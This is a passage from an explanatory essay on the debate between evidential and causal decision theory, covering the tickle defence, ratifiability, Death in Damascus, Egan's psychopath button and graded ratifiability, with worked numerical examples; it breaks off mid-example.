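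Bermúdez has also argued that EDT will agree with CDT in realistic cases. Gallow explains in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, a review of an essay collection, that Bermúdez thinks a realistic agent can gather all the readily available information about the prediction before she chooses, so her choice tells her nothing new. Bermúdez counts a decision as a Newcomb problem only if the two theories disagree about it, and therefore denies that such cases are Newcomb problems. Lewis was willing to use the name even when the theories agree, so the dispute is partly about how to use the term.

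Whether a player's choice is evidence about what others will do also depends on what she already knows. The person who thought that either 80% or 20% of people would cooperate could treat her own choice as evidence only because she didn't know which figure was right. If she learned that it was 20%, she would expect each of the others to cooperate with probability 0.2 whatever she did, and according to EDT she should then take the $1,000, even with Lewis's prizes.

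## Evidential decision theory defended, 1981–2023

In the early 1980s several philosophers argued that a thoughtful smoker is like a player who knows how many people cooperate. If she already knows whatever her choice could reveal about the lesion, EDT doesn't recommend giving up a harmless pleasure just to avoid bad news. Ellery Eells developed this argument most fully, in a 1981 article and his book *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982). He wanted to show that EDT, without using the concept of cause, recommends smoking and two-boxing after all.

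### The tickle defence

Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, explains the argument's name by imagining a player who feels a tickle in her little finger if and only if the predictor has put the million in the box. Once she has noticed whether her finger tickles, her choice gives her no further information about the box. Real players have no such tickle, but Eells thought that a rational agent always has a substitute, a "metatickle", because she knows her own beliefs and desires.

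The lesion must make people smoke in some way. Eells assumed that it can do this to a rational person only by giving her beliefs and desires that make smoking look best, and that she believes this herself. Suppose, for illustration, that it works by causing an urge to smoke, and that we have figures for 4,000 people:

| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Urge, smokes | 1,575 | 175 |
| Urge, abstains | 225 | 25 |
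| No urge, smokes | 25 | 225 |
| No urge, abstains | 175 | 1,575 |

In the whole population, 1,600 of the 2,000 smokers have the lesion, and so do 400 of the 2,000 abstainers. These are the probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 that made EDT seem to recommend abstaining. But among people with the urge, 90% of the smokers and 90% of the abstainers have the lesion. A woman who knows that she has the urge therefore calculates

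$$V(\text{smoke}) = 0.9 \times (-990) + 0.1 \times 10 = -890$$

$$V(\text{abstain}) = 0.9 \times (-1{,}000) + 0.1 \times 0 = -900$$

If she knows that she doesn't have the urge, smoking has a value of −90 and abstaining has a value of −100. Smoking is better by 10 whether or not she has the urge, and CDT also recommends it. The urge is the bad news, and abstaining doesn't change whether she has it.

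Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, gives the general argument. Let *T* be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires and *C* the common cause. If *C* influences the act *A* only through *T*, then once we know *T*, learning whether *C* is present doesn't change the probability of *A*:

$$P(A \mid T \wedge C) = P(A \mid T \wedge \neg C)$$

Probabilistic independence works in both directions, so learning that she performs *A* doesn't change the probability of *C* either:

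$$P(C \mid A \wedge T) = P(C \mid T)$$

*T* therefore screens off the act from the common cause. The same argument applies to two-boxing. Something about the player led the predictor to make his prediction, and it influences her choice through her beliefs and desires. Once she knows these, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the opaque box, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. Nozick had made the same observation about his would-be scholar, whose taste for academic life was already evidence about his genes.

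The common cause might instead change how a person makes decisions without changing her desires. Eells thought that a rational agent could ignore this possibility, because she would believe that her training and whatever else made her rational affect how she decides far more than the common cause does.

### How much self-knowledge the defence needs

Causal theorists took the argument seriously. Price (2011) recalls in *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* that Skyrms had heard it independently from four philosophers, including Jeffrey and Lewis, and thought one could push it very far but not far enough. Lewis accepted that if full rationality includes self-knowledge, a fully rational agent could never face a Newcomb problem. But he thought decision theory should also advise people who are only partly rational. Such a person may be unable to tell, before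 she acts, how strong her desires are, or something other than her beliefs and desires may influence her choice.

The figures for the 4,000 people show how sure the smoker must be of her urge for the defence to work. Suppose she is 99% sure, before she chooses, that she has it. Few people without the urge smoke, so abstaining would still be some evidence that she lacks it. The probability that she has the lesion is about 0.90 if she smokes and 0.85 if she abstains. *V* is then about −889 for smoking and −847 for abstaining, so under EDT she should abstain. Under EDT she should smoke only if she is more than about 99.8% sure of her urge. The threshold depends on how much worse cancer is than going without a cigarette, but when the stakes are this unequal, a little doubt about her urge brings back the original problem.

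The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a different doubt, which Horwich raised in 1987. An agent may know exactly what she believes and wants without knowing how her beliefs and desires produce her choice. She may doubt, for instance, that she chooses by maximizing expected utility. If so, she can still learn something about herself from her choice that the predictor may have known.

Huttegger thinks that Lewis's objection proves too much, because any theory of rational choice is hard to apply. To apply CDT, for example, an agent has to identify all the relevant causal relationships and decide how probable each possibility is. He wants to compare the two theories at their best, and treats how well real people can follow them as a separate question. He also points out that knowledge of one's own beliefs need not be conscious, since the beliefs themselves may be unconscious. This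 is a fair reply if the question is what ideal agents would do. But in the smoking case CDT recommends smoking whatever the agent believes about her urges, while EDT does so only if she knows them very well, so Lewis can say that CDT is more reliable here.

### Deliberation with feedback

In 1984 Eells described how an agent might gain the self-knowledge that his argument requires. She calculates *V* for each act and begins to lean towards one. She then notices this, revises her probabilities to account for it, calculates again, and continues until nothing changes. Eells argued that by this point her acts will no longer be evidence about anything she thinks they don't influence.

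Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, grants this for the sake of argument but replies that it isn't enough. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is better whatever the opaque box contains, so if the act is no evidence about the contents, the probability of the million doesn't affect which act is best. In other problems, the best act depends on how probable the relevant states are, and deliberation can change those probabilities.

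His example is a woman in a cinema who wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. She also believes that when there is popcorn, and only then, the word POPCORN!!! flashes on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice. She is highly suggestible, so if she does go to the lobby, it will almost certainly be because the signal has influenced her. Sobel ranks the outcomes without giving them numbers. Suppose they are worth the following:

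| | Popcorn | No popcorn |
|---|---|---|
| Go | 10 | −10 |
| Stay | −5 | 0 |

Suppose she thinks she has a 1% chance of going, and that the probability of popcorn is 0.95 if she goes and 0.01 if she stays, which makes the overall chance of popcorn about 2%. *V* is 9 for going and −0.05 for staying, while *U* is about −9.6 for going and −0.1 for staying. Under EDT she leans towards going. She takes this as a sign that there is popcorn, which makes going look better still. She ends up almost certain that there is popcorn whether she goes or not. Her act then stops being evidence, as Eells said it would, but by now her deliberation has persuaded her to go. Sobel thinks the only sensible choice was to stay, because she began nearly sure that there was no popcorn.

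A defender of Eells could object that the woman shouldn't trust this process, because her inclination to go to the lobby comes from a calculation and not from a subliminal signal. Sobel mentions a version that avoids this reply, in which the manager is very good at predicting who will come and stocks popcorn accordingly. But that version is much closer to Newcomb's problem, and a one-boxer won't agree that the woman should obviously stay in her seat. Sobel concluded in a later book that even when the tickle defence leads EDT to the right answer, it does so for the wrong reasons.

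### Jeffrey's ratifiable acts

Jeffrey also wanted EDT to recommend two-boxing, and in 1981 he proposed changing his own theory to advise agents to make ratifiable decisions. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best when the agent supposes they have decided on it. Jeffrey also described this as choosing for the person one expects to be when one has chosen.

The proposal depends on a gap between deciding and acting. A player may decide to take one box and then, through some slip, take both. Suppose that the predictor is right about 99% of decisions, and that a slip is no evidence about what he predicted. *V* then has these values:

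| | Takes one box | Takes both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Has decided on one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Has decided on both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

If an agent has decided to take one box, she should expect to find the million in it, but she would get $1,000 more if her hand slipped and she took both. One-boxing is therefore not ratifiable. If she has decided to take both boxes, taking both is still better by $1,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable. Jeffrey reached this result without mentioning causes, although he had to treat decisions as separate from the acts that follow them.

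In the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983), Jeffrey wrote that his ratifiability rule gave the right solutions in many of the troublesome cases but "(alas! not all)". Bas van Fraassen had suggested a prisoner's dilemma in which whatever might prevent one prisoner from carrying out his decision would probably affect the other in the same way. In Jeffrey's version, each prisoner gets four years if both confess and one year if both stay silent. If a prisoner decides to confess but something stops him, the same thing has probably stopped the other prisoner too, so he can expect one year instead of four. Confessing is therefore not ratifiable. Staying silent is ratifiable by similar reasoning, but Jeffrey still thought that the prisoner should confess.

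Sobel doubts that this case is plausible. A stroke might stop a man from confessing, and truth serum might make him confess against his will, but it is hard to see why he should think such things would happen to both prisoners or to neither. Sobel's stronger objection is again the popcorn case. If the woman decides to go and then, say, has a stroke, she learns nothing from it about the popcorn, which she now expects to be there, so going is ratifiable. But if she decides to stay and then finds herself heading for the lobby, the signal has probably affected her, so there probably is popcorn. Staying is therefore not ratifiable, and Jeffrey's rule also recommends going to the lobby.

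### Evidentialists who take one box

Eells and Jeffrey agreed with causal theorists about what to do and disagreed only about why. In the *Preface to this edition* (2016) of Eells's book, one of CDT's founders remarks that Jeffrey, the architect of EDT, never defended its apparent conclusions. Other evidentialists accepted those conclusions.

Horwich (1985), in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem*, argues that our intuitions about familiar choices can't settle the dispute, because the two theories agree about them. He allows that one can invent a case with no tickle by stipulating that smoking is evidence of cancer whatever the agent knows. But he considers such a case as unrealistic as Newcomb's problem, and he doesn't think anyone's intuitions about it have much authority. He answers Lewis's worry about partly rational agents by saying that an act can be right given a person's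 beliefs even if the beliefs are irrational. On this view, if the smoker abstains because she misjudges her own urges, the error is in her self-knowledge, not her decision theory.

Horwich had four reasons for preferring EDT. CDT is more complicated, and it implies that in some situations every available act would be irrational. It also counts an act's connections with later events but not equally strong connections with earlier ones, which Horwich considered arbitrary. Lastly, it separates what an agent ought to do from what she ought to hope for. Causal theorists are unlikely to find the last two reasons persuasive. They think an agent can reasonably disregard what she can't influence, and they already accept that the best news and the best act can differ.

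In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed also defends EDT and its advice to take one box, and denies that causation matters to practical rationality. Some of his objections to CDT concern determinism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, others rely on a disputed principle about sequences of choices. The encyclopedia holds that a sequence is rational if each choice in it is rational when the agent makes it. A causal theorist who accepts this can reject those objections.

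### Price's middle position

In 1986 Huw Price argued, much as Eells had, that an agent who has already worked out how probable the common cause is can ignore any evidence her act might give about it. In a later paper he combines this view with one-boxing. He thinks a smoker who treats her choice as evidence about her genes is making a mistake about probabilities, and that under EDT she should smoke once she corrects it. But if a predictor is so uncanny that a player's choice is evidence about the prediction however well she knows herself, Price thinks she should take one box.

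He argues for this with an example. God offers you a free bet on a fair coin, which pays $100 for a correct bet on heads and $50 for a correct bet on tails. With a 50% chance of each, betting on heads is worth $50 and betting on tails $25. Satan then tells you, truthfully, that when you bet on this coin, it lands tails about 99% of the time. If you believe him, betting on heads is worth $1 and betting on tails $49.50.

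Lewis held that credences should normally match known chances, but that people with information from something like a crystal ball should use it. He should therefore advise betting on tails. Suppose that you may also decline to bet. Satan's tip then tells you only how the coin will land if you bet, so it is now evidence that depends on your act, which Lewis wanted to keep out of *U*. If Lewis uses heads and tails as his dependency hypotheses and gives each a probability of 0.5, CDT recommends betting on heads. It would be strange if the option of turning down a free bet reversed the right answer. If he instead uses the single hypothesis that the coin is fair, the news value of each bet can include Satan's tip, as it included the hunch in Rabinowicz's case. CDT then recommends tails, but it seems to do so by following the evidence after all.

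Price then changes the bet to resemble Newcomb's problem. The opaque box will contain the million if a fair coin, tossed at midnight, lands tails. Satan says the coin lands tails in 99% of cases where people take one box and heads in 99% of cases where they take both. The payoffs and probabilities now match those in Newcomb's problem, and Price thinks that anyone who followed the evidence in the earlier bet should do so again and take one box.

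Price explains how a causal theorist can resist this last step. Someone who takes one box and finds the million would have had $1,000 more by taking both, if the coin had landed the same way, whereas someone who bets on tails and wins would have won nothing by betting on heads. Price responds by questioning what we mean by causation. He proposes that an event depends causally on an act if an expert, deliberating about whether to perform the act, would treat the act as evidence for the event. By this definition the smoker doesn't influence her genes, but the player does influence the prediction, and CDT agrees with EDT that she should take one box. Price allows people to keep the ordinary concept of cause, but he thinks they should then follow the evidence in these strange cases, as Lewis did with crystal balls.

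Price expects his opponents to call this a verbal trick, and the complaint has some force. A two-boxer takes both boxes because her choice won't change what is in the box, and a new definition of "cause" doesn't address that reason. The argument from the bets is a more serious problem for Lewis, although Adam Bales and Gallow have since argued that CDT can handle foreknowledge of chance events without Price's proposal.

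### Huttegger's reconciliation

Huttegger returned to Eells's project because Skyrms had found a problem in it. In Skyrms's model of deliberation, the agent becomes steadily more confident that she will perform whichever act currently has the higher *V*. As she becomes more certain what she will do, her act becomes weaker evidence about the box, because she already knows her own beliefs and desires.

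Let *g* be the probability that the box is full given one-boxing, minus the probability that it is full given two-boxing. Then

$$V(\text{one box}) - V(\text{two boxes}) = 1{,}000{,}000\,g - 1{,}000$$

so one-boxing has the higher *V* whenever *g* is above 0.001. An undecided player starts with a large *g* and leans towards one box. As she grows more certain, *g* shrinks, and when it reaches 0.001 the two acts have equal value and she stops. If she became any more certain of one-boxing, *g* would fall further and two-boxing would look better, which would push her back. For example, if *g* is 0.98 when she is undecided and shrinks in proportion to *x*(1 − *x*), where *x* is her probability of two-boxing, she gets stuck when *x* is about 1 in 4,000. In Skyrms's words, she is "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". She becomes certain of two-boxing only if she was almost certain of it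 to begin with.

Eells replied that an agent also feels some urgency to decide, which would get her past such a sticking point. Huttegger objects that whether someone rushes or procrastinates is not part of her preferences, so appealing to urgency amounts to a new decision theory.

His own solution is to stop linking self-knowledge to certainty about the act. An agent can go on learning about her beliefs and desires even when two acts look equally good, so *g* should keep shrinking for as long as she deliberates. Starting from Huttegger's figures of 0.9 and 0.1, her deliberation might go as follows:

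| Probability of a full box, given one box / both boxes | *V*(one box) | *V*(two boxes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.6 / 0.4 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.5005 / 0.4995 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.5 / 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

At first she leans towards one box. In the third row, where Skyrms's player would stop, she keeps thinking, *g* falls below 0.001, and from then on she becomes more and more certain that she will take both. (Oddly, she ends up thinking the box is as likely to be full as empty, but only because the two probabilities in the example always add up to 1. Huttegger also describes versions in which she ends up sure that it is empty.) He shows that the result doesn't depend on the exact speed of either process, provided that her act eventually stops being evidence.

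This proviso can fail. If the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how she makes decisions than she can discover by thinking, her choice will remain evidence about the prediction, and EDT may still recommend one box. Huttegger considers her position peculiar because she believes that hidden factors influence her choice. She therefore doesn't see herself as acting with integrity, his term for acting purely on her beliefs, her desires and the rule she accepts. He concludes that EDT and CDT disagree only when an agent expects not to be fully effective. He doesn't go as far as the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who had claimed that a person's present choice is never evidence about the past for her, though it may be for others. If Ramsey was right, EDT always recommends two-boxing.

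Huttegger's result narrows the disagreement, but Newcomb's problem may still fall within it. With the usual prizes, the agent's self-knowledge has to remove nearly all the evidence, since a *g* of 0.002 is enough for EDT to recommend one box. Neal's conditions for a proper Newcomb problem rule out the self-knowledge that Huttegger's agent acquires. Huttegger's result also depends on two-boxing being dominant. Khan finds that it doesn't carry over straightforwardly to problems in which each act looks worse once the agent leans towards it, because the outcome can then depend on exactly how her probabilities change as she deliberates.

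### Probabilities for one's own acts

All these models of deliberation assume that an agent can assign probabilities to her own acts while she is still choosing. Isaac Levi denied this and held that deliberation crowds out prediction, so someone who is making up her mind has no degree of belief about what she will do. He concluded that Newcomb's problem and both theories that try to solve it rest on a mistake.

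The objection seems more serious for EDT. *V* uses probabilities conditional on the act, which Jeffrey defined by dividing by the act's own probability, so *V* is undefined without it. A defender might try to avoid this by treating conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them by division. James Joyce replied in 2002 that CDT does not need probabilities for acts, because it can use the causal probability of a state in place of *P*(*S* | *A*). But he also thought Levi was wrong, and that a deliberating agent may reasonably have probabilities for their own acts.

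Part of the resistance to credences about one's own acts comes from the practice of measuring credences by bets. If someone will take either side of a bet that puts $60 on an event against $40, her credence in the event is 0.6. This method works badly for her own acts, because betting $60 that she will take one box gives her a new reason to take one box. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares this to a thermometer that warms or cools the liquid it is measuring. The liquid still had a temperature before it was measured, and a player may likewise have a credence about her own choice even if a bet would disturb it.

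In 2007 Joyce added that an agent who regards herself as free need not base her beliefs about her own acts on the evidence she had beforehand, because her decision is also evidence about what she will do. A player who has taken one box many times may decide to take both today and so become certain that she will, even though an observer who knew her record would bet against it.

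## Choices that are evidence against themselves, 1978–2024

If an agent's decision gives her new evidence about what she will do, it can also give her new evidence about the state of the world. In Newcomb's problem this doesn't change CDT's advice, because the expected payoff of two-boxing is $1,000 higher than that of one-boxing whatever the player expects to do. In other problems, leaning towards one act gives the agent evidence that another would be better, and CDT then recommends the other act. Philosophers call this decision instability.

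### Death in Damascus

The standard case is an old story that Gibbard and Harper retold in their 1978 paper. A man meets Death in a market in Damascus. Death looks surprised and tells the man he will come for him the next day. The man flees to Aleppo overnight and finds Death there. Death explains that their appointment was always in Aleppo, which is why he was surprised to see the man in Damascus.

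To turn the story into a decision problem, suppose that Death has predicted where the man will be and will wait in that city, with no way of finding out where the man actually goes. Suppose also that Death is right 90% of the time, whichever city the man chooses, and that surviving is worth 10 and dying 0. Let *a* be the man's credence that he will go to Aleppo. His credence that Death will be there is then 0.9*a* + 0.1(1 − *a*), or 0.1 + 0.8*a*, so

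$$U(\text{Aleppo}) = 10 \times (0.9 - 0.8a) = 9 - 8a$$

$$U(\text{Damascus}) = 10 \times (0.1 + 0.8a) = 1 + 8a$$

| Credence that he will go to Aleppo | *U*(Aleppo) | *U*(Damascus) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.2 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 8.2 |

If the man in the Death in Damascus case expects to stay in Damascus, Aleppo looks much safer, but if that makes him confident that he will go to Aleppo, Damascus looks much safer. His credences can settle only when he thinks he is equally likely to stay or go, because the two cities then look equally safe. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* points out that whichever city he decides on, CDT then favours the other, so both choices seem irrational even though he has no other option.

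EDT doesn't have this problem. *V* is 1 for each city, however likely the man thinks he is to go there, so EDT is indifferent between them. Reed Richter used cases like this one against CDT in the 1980s. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such cases show that CDT needs to be extended but don't refute it.

In *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020), Gallow is most troubled by how predictable the reversal is. The man knew before he began that deciding on Aleppo would be evidence that Death was there. CDT's advice changes after he decides because of something he could have taken into account from the start.

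### Egan's psychopath button

The original Death in Damascus is symmetrical, so few people will have a strong opinion about which city the man should choose. Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, which appeared in a journal in 2007, looked for unstable cases where one choice is obviously wrong and CDT recommends it. In the best known of them, Paul is wondering whether to press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live with them than die, and he is fairly sure that only a psychopath would press the button. Suppose the outcomes have these utilities:

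| | Paul is not a psychopath | Paul is a psychopath |
|---|---|---|
| Press | 10 | −100 |
| Don't press | 0 | 0 |

Suppose that Paul's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.05, but 0.9 conditional on his pressing the button. Then

$$U(\text{press}) = 0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times (-100) = 4.5$$

$$V(\text{press}) = 0.1 \times 10 + 0.9 \times (-100) = -89$$

CDT therefore recommends pressing and EDT recommends leaving the button alone.

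Egan thinks it would plainly be irrational for Paul to press. He explains this with the general principle that, in a choice between two options with payoffs like these, it is irrational to take the one you confidently expect to cause the worse outcome. If Paul presses, he should be confident that pressing will kill him. CDT doesn't account for this because it uses the credences Paul has before he takes his act into account.

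The same feature of CDT allows the smoker in the lesion case to go on smoking, and cases like hers had made Egan a causal theorist. But smoking is better for her by 10 whether or not she has the lesion, so evidence about the lesion has no bearing on which act is better. Paul's evidence about the state does bear directly on what pressing would do, because pressing is better by 10 in one state and worse by 100 in the other. This difference makes it possible to hold, as Egan did, that CDT is right to ignore the smoker's evidence and wrong to ignore Paul's. He concluded that both CDT and evidential decision theory were mistaken, and admitted that he had no third theory to replace them.

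His other examples have the same structure. Mary is thinking of shooting Alfred, which is worth 10 to her if she hits him and −10 if she misses, while not shooting is worth 0. She has practised and has a good gun, so she thinks she would probably hit him if she shot. But she knows that most people who shoot have a brain lesion that spoils their aim at the last moment. A time traveller wants to save a document from the fire at the library of Alexandria. If he has enough equipment and accomplices, he may think he would prevent the fire if he tried. But he knows that the fire happened, so he would do better to smuggle the document out beforehand. If a reliable oracle tells someone to expect a bite from a rabid dog, they should get vaccinated rather than poison the neighbours' dogs.

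Egan relies on his readers' reactions to these cases. Nearly everyone he asked thought it irrational to press the button, but he reports that some people don't find it irrational for Mary to shoot. He doesn't claim to have run a survey. Even if he is right about the reactions, a causal theorist can ask whether CDT recommends the acts that people find irrational.

### Letting deliberation run

Paul's credences are consistent only if he is almost certain that he won't press. If his probability of pressing is *x*, then the probability that he both presses and is a psychopath is 0.9*x*. This can't be more than 0.05, his credence that he is a psychopath, so *x* is at most 1/18. Wolfgang Schwarz thinks the case touches on an easily overlooked connection between rational choice and rational credence. CDT recommends pressing only while Paul thinks he is very unlikely to press, so if he starts to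 follow the recommendation, he no longer has the credences that supported it.

James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius both built a defence of CDT on this point. In their view, Paul shouldn't act on his first calculation while he can still get relevant information for free by noticing which way he is leaning. If *p* is his credence that he is a psychopath,

$$U(\text{press}) = 10(1-p) - 100p = 10 - 110p$$

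which is zero when *p* is 1/11, or about 0.09. Suppose that his credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01 conditional on his not pressing. His initial probability of pressing is then about 4.5%. As he warms to the idea, *p* rises, and by the time he is about 9% likely to press it has reached 1/11 and the options tie. If he became any more inclined to press, pressing would look worse than not pressing, and if he became less inclined, it would look better. His deliberation therefore comes to rest with him about 91% sure that he will leave the button alone.

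Paul's deliberation has ended in a tie, so it has not settled what he will do. If he breaks the tie by pressing, he will then be 90% sure that he is a psychopath and will wish he hadn't pressed. Joyce and Arntzenius agree that an agent may regret whatever act results from such deliberation, but Arntzenius thinks the regret counts against the act's rationality and Joyce does not. Joyce can answer the charge that CDT requires Paul to press. But if an agent may choose either of two tied options, CDT still permits Paul to press, and people who share Egan's reaction will object to that too.

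Arif Ahmed and Ralph Wedgwood reject the whole approach because they think deliberation should end with an option, not a set of probabilities. One of the examples in *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* shows why this might matter. An agent may take a red, a green or a transparent box, and a demon has filled the first two according to a prediction:

| | Predicted red | Predicted green | Predicted transparent |
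|---|---|---|---|
| Red | £120 | £90 | £100 |
| Green | £130 | £70 | £100 |
| Transparent | £100 | £100 | £100 |

If she begins with equal credence in each prediction, red has the highest *U*, but once she leans strongly towards red, green looks better. If she is sure that the demon is right, her deliberation can settle when she is two-thirds likely to take red and one-third likely to take green, because both are then worth £110. This tie gives her no reason to avoid green, yet she knows that she will get £120 if she takes red and only £70 if she takes green, which is less than the £100 in the transparent box.

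Other defenders think CDT needs no repair. Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, uses Death in Damascus to illustrate deliberation and argues that a simple response resolves Mary's case and others like it. *Causal Decision Theory is Safe from Psychopaths* also concludes that the theory needs no modification. Bales (2020) argues that whether Egan's objection succeeds depends partly on what an option is, and that the objection fails if we combine one view of options with Michael Bratman's account of intentions.

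### Ratifiable acts within CDT

Paul Weirich (1985) and William Harper (1986) gave CDT a rule of its own about acts that the agent would regret. Jeffrey had already asked agents to make ratifiable decisions, but he used evidential expected utility and separated the decision from the act. Weirich and Harper dropped the separation and used *U*. Write *U*ₐ(*B*) for the utility that act *B* would have if the agent learned that she was performing *A*:

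$$U_A(B) = \sum_K P(K \mid A)\,u(K \wedge B)$$

*A* is ratifiable if *U*ₐ(*A*) is at least as high as *U*ₐ(*B*) for every alternative *B*. In Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. Pressing the button isn't ratifiable either, since given that Paul presses, the utility of pressing is −89 and the utility of not pressing is 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as an adequate answer to Egan, on the grounds that his cases are a problem for using the same information to evaluate every act, which causal theorists don't have to do.

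But not pressing also fails the test. If Paul doesn't press the button, he is 99% sure that he isn't a psychopath, so pressing would have a utility of 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. Neither city is ratifiable in Death in Damascus, so a rule of choosing ratifiable acts doesn't settle what to do in the cases that prompted it.

Even when ratifiability gives advice, the advice can be poor. In an example of Brian Skyrms's that Gallow discusses, an agent must pick one of three shells, F, G or H. There is always $1 under F. If an infallible predictor expected her to pick F, he put nothing under G or H. If he expected G, he put $9 under G and $10 under H, and if he expected H, he put $10 under G and $9 under H. Only F is ratifiable, because if she picks G she will wish she had picked H, and vice versa. But she would get $9 by picking G or H, and only $1 by picking F. It seems perverse to give up $8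 to avoid regretting the loss of $1.

In "Smokers and Psychos" (2010), Ahmed argued that if Newcomb's problem and similar cases don't refute CDT, Egan's don't either. In "Push the Button" (2012), he added that Egan's analysis, when extended to other problems, makes every option irrational. Death in Damascus already points to this difficulty, since whichever city the man chooses, he confidently expects that the other would have been better.

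Gallow describes a three-option case that he compares with Ahmed's. A predictor who is right 80% of the time has put money in one of three boxes, P, Q or R. If he predicted P, he put $50 in R. If he predicted Q, he put $150 in P. If he predicted R, he put $100 in Q. An agent who takes P should expect that R would have paid $25 more on average. If she takes Q, she should expect that P would have paid $110 more, and if she takes R, that Q would have paid $75 more. If taking an option is always irrational when one expects another to be better, she has no rational choice. Egan could restrict his principle to cases where it permits at least one option, but that would not help him with the button, because Paul also expects to do worse by leaving it alone.

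### Degrees of ratifiability

The two mistakes Paul might make are of very different sizes, however. If he presses, he expects to be 89 worse off than if he hadn't. If he doesn't, he expects to be only 8.9 worse off than if he had. Gallow and David Barnett (2022) independently proposed that choices between two acts should depend on this comparison. *A*'s degree of ratifiability, when *B* is the only alternative, is

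$$R(A) = U_A(A) - U_A(B)$$

and the agent should choose the act for which this figure is higher, even if it is negative for both. The table applies the formula to the button, to Newcomb's problem and to two variants of Death in Damascus that Gallow devised.

| Problem | Degrees of ratifiability | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopath button | press −89, don't press −8.9 | don't press |
| Newcomb's problem | one box −$1,000, both boxes +$1,000 | both boxes |
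| Death, who tends to guess Damascus | Aleppo −2, Damascus −8 | Aleppo |
| Cake from a fairy godmother | Aleppo +2, Damascus +8 | Damascus |

In Gallow's version of Death in Damascus, the man meets Death with probability 0.9 if he goes to Damascus and 0.6 if he goes to Aleppo. Given that he goes to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 4 and Damascus 6, a difference of −2. Given that he goes to Damascus, Damascus is worth 1 and Aleppo 9. Orthodox CDT favours Aleppo if his credence that he will go there is below 4/5, and Damascus if it is above. The formula favours Aleppo whatever he expects to do.

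EDT would also send him to Aleppo, because it compares the acts by *U*ₐ(*A*), which is 4 for Aleppo and 1 for the alternative. Unlike EDT, the new proposal subtracts what the rival act would have achieved in the same circumstances. In Newcomb's problem this removes the million, which the player would get from either act if it is there, and leaves only the $1,000. Gallow explains the difference by distinguishing two kinds of evidence an act can provide. He thinks an agent should ignore evidence about what the world has already provided, but should consider evidence about how much the act will improve on it.

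Gallow and Barnett disagree when there are more than two options. Barnett only compares options in pairs, so in the case of the three boxes he prefers P to Q, Q to R and R to P. He acknowledges that his theory can lead to such cycles. Gallow considers cyclic preferences irrational. He treats each comparison as a reason whose strength is the difference between the two options' degrees of ratifiability, which is 115 for P over Q, 80 for Q over R and 15 for R over P. He accepts the reasons from strongest to weakest and discards any that would complete a cycle, a method he borrowed from Nicolaus Tideman's work on voting. The agent therefore discards the reason for R over P and takes P.

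Jack Spencer objected in 2023 that graded ratifiability can forbid an act that the agent is going to perform and that has better prospects than any alternative, given the information that she performs it. Gallow's cake case is an example. A fairy godmother has left a cake worth 10 in whichever city she predicted the agent would choose. If the agent goes to Damascus, the probability that the cake is there is 0.9, and if she goes to Aleppo, the probability that it is there is 0.6. If she is certain that she is going to Aleppo, she should value Aleppo at 6 and Damascus at 4. Yet graded ratifiability requires Damascus, because Damascus is better by 8 if she goes there, while Aleppo is better by only 2 if she goes there. An orthodox causal theorist will say that going to Aleppo is the right thing for her to do and that graded ratifiability forbids it.

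Gallow thinks CDT's advice here should not depend on what she initially expected to do. She can make herself confident that she will go to Damascus simply by deciding to, and going there will then have the higher *U*. He also points out that adding more ways of doing the same thing can change CDT's advice. Suppose she always begins by thinking each route equally likely. If there is one road to each city, CDT recommends Damascus. If there are instead five equally good roads to Aleppo, her credence that she will go there starts at 5/6, above the threshold of 4/5, and CDT recommends Aleppo. This objection is strong if she starts with equal credences by default, but weaker if her starting credences reflect real evidence about herself, which may also be evidence about where the cake is.

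### Paying to be unpredictable

Tossing a coin might seem to help the man in Damascus. If he lets a fair coin choose his city and Death can't predict how it will land, he has an even chance of surviving. The toss is ratifiable if he doesn't have to pay for it, since neither city gives him a better chance when Death is equally likely to be in each. Game theorists also recommend tossing a coin in Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they don't. If both players toss their coins, neither could do better by choosing a side.

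In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Ahmed supposes that the man has to pay for the coin. If it costs 1 on the scale where survival is worth 10, buying it is worth 5 − 1 = 4, wherever Death is. *V* is 1 for simply going to either city, so EDT recommends buying the coin. CDT never does, whatever the man believes about where Death is. Death is in exactly one of the two cities, so *U*(Aleppo) and *U*(Damascus) always add up to 10, and at least one of them must be 5 or more, which is higher than the coin's 4.

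Ahmed thinks this shows that CDT is false, because anyone playing hide-and-seek for such stakes should want to play against somebody who can't predict where he hides. A causal theorist can give the same answer as in Newcomb's problem. Buying the coin is good news, but one of the cities is safe already, and paying to toss a coin doesn't make either city safer. But she has to accept that a man who follows this reasoning and simply picks a city will have only a 10% chance of surviving, when buying the coin would have given him a 50% chance.

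The argument has persuaded some two-boxers. On Gallow's theory the man should buy the coin, because if he buys it he expects a city would have been better by only 1, whereas if he just goes to a city he expects the coin would have been better by 3. But the same reasoning can lead to an act that is worse in every state. Spencer and Ian Wells (2019) described a case in which an agent points to a white or a black box and receives its contents. A predictor has put $100 in whichever box she expected the agent not to choose. Her predictions are perfect for people who point with their left hand and no better than chance for people who point with their right, but using the right hand costs a small fee, say $1.

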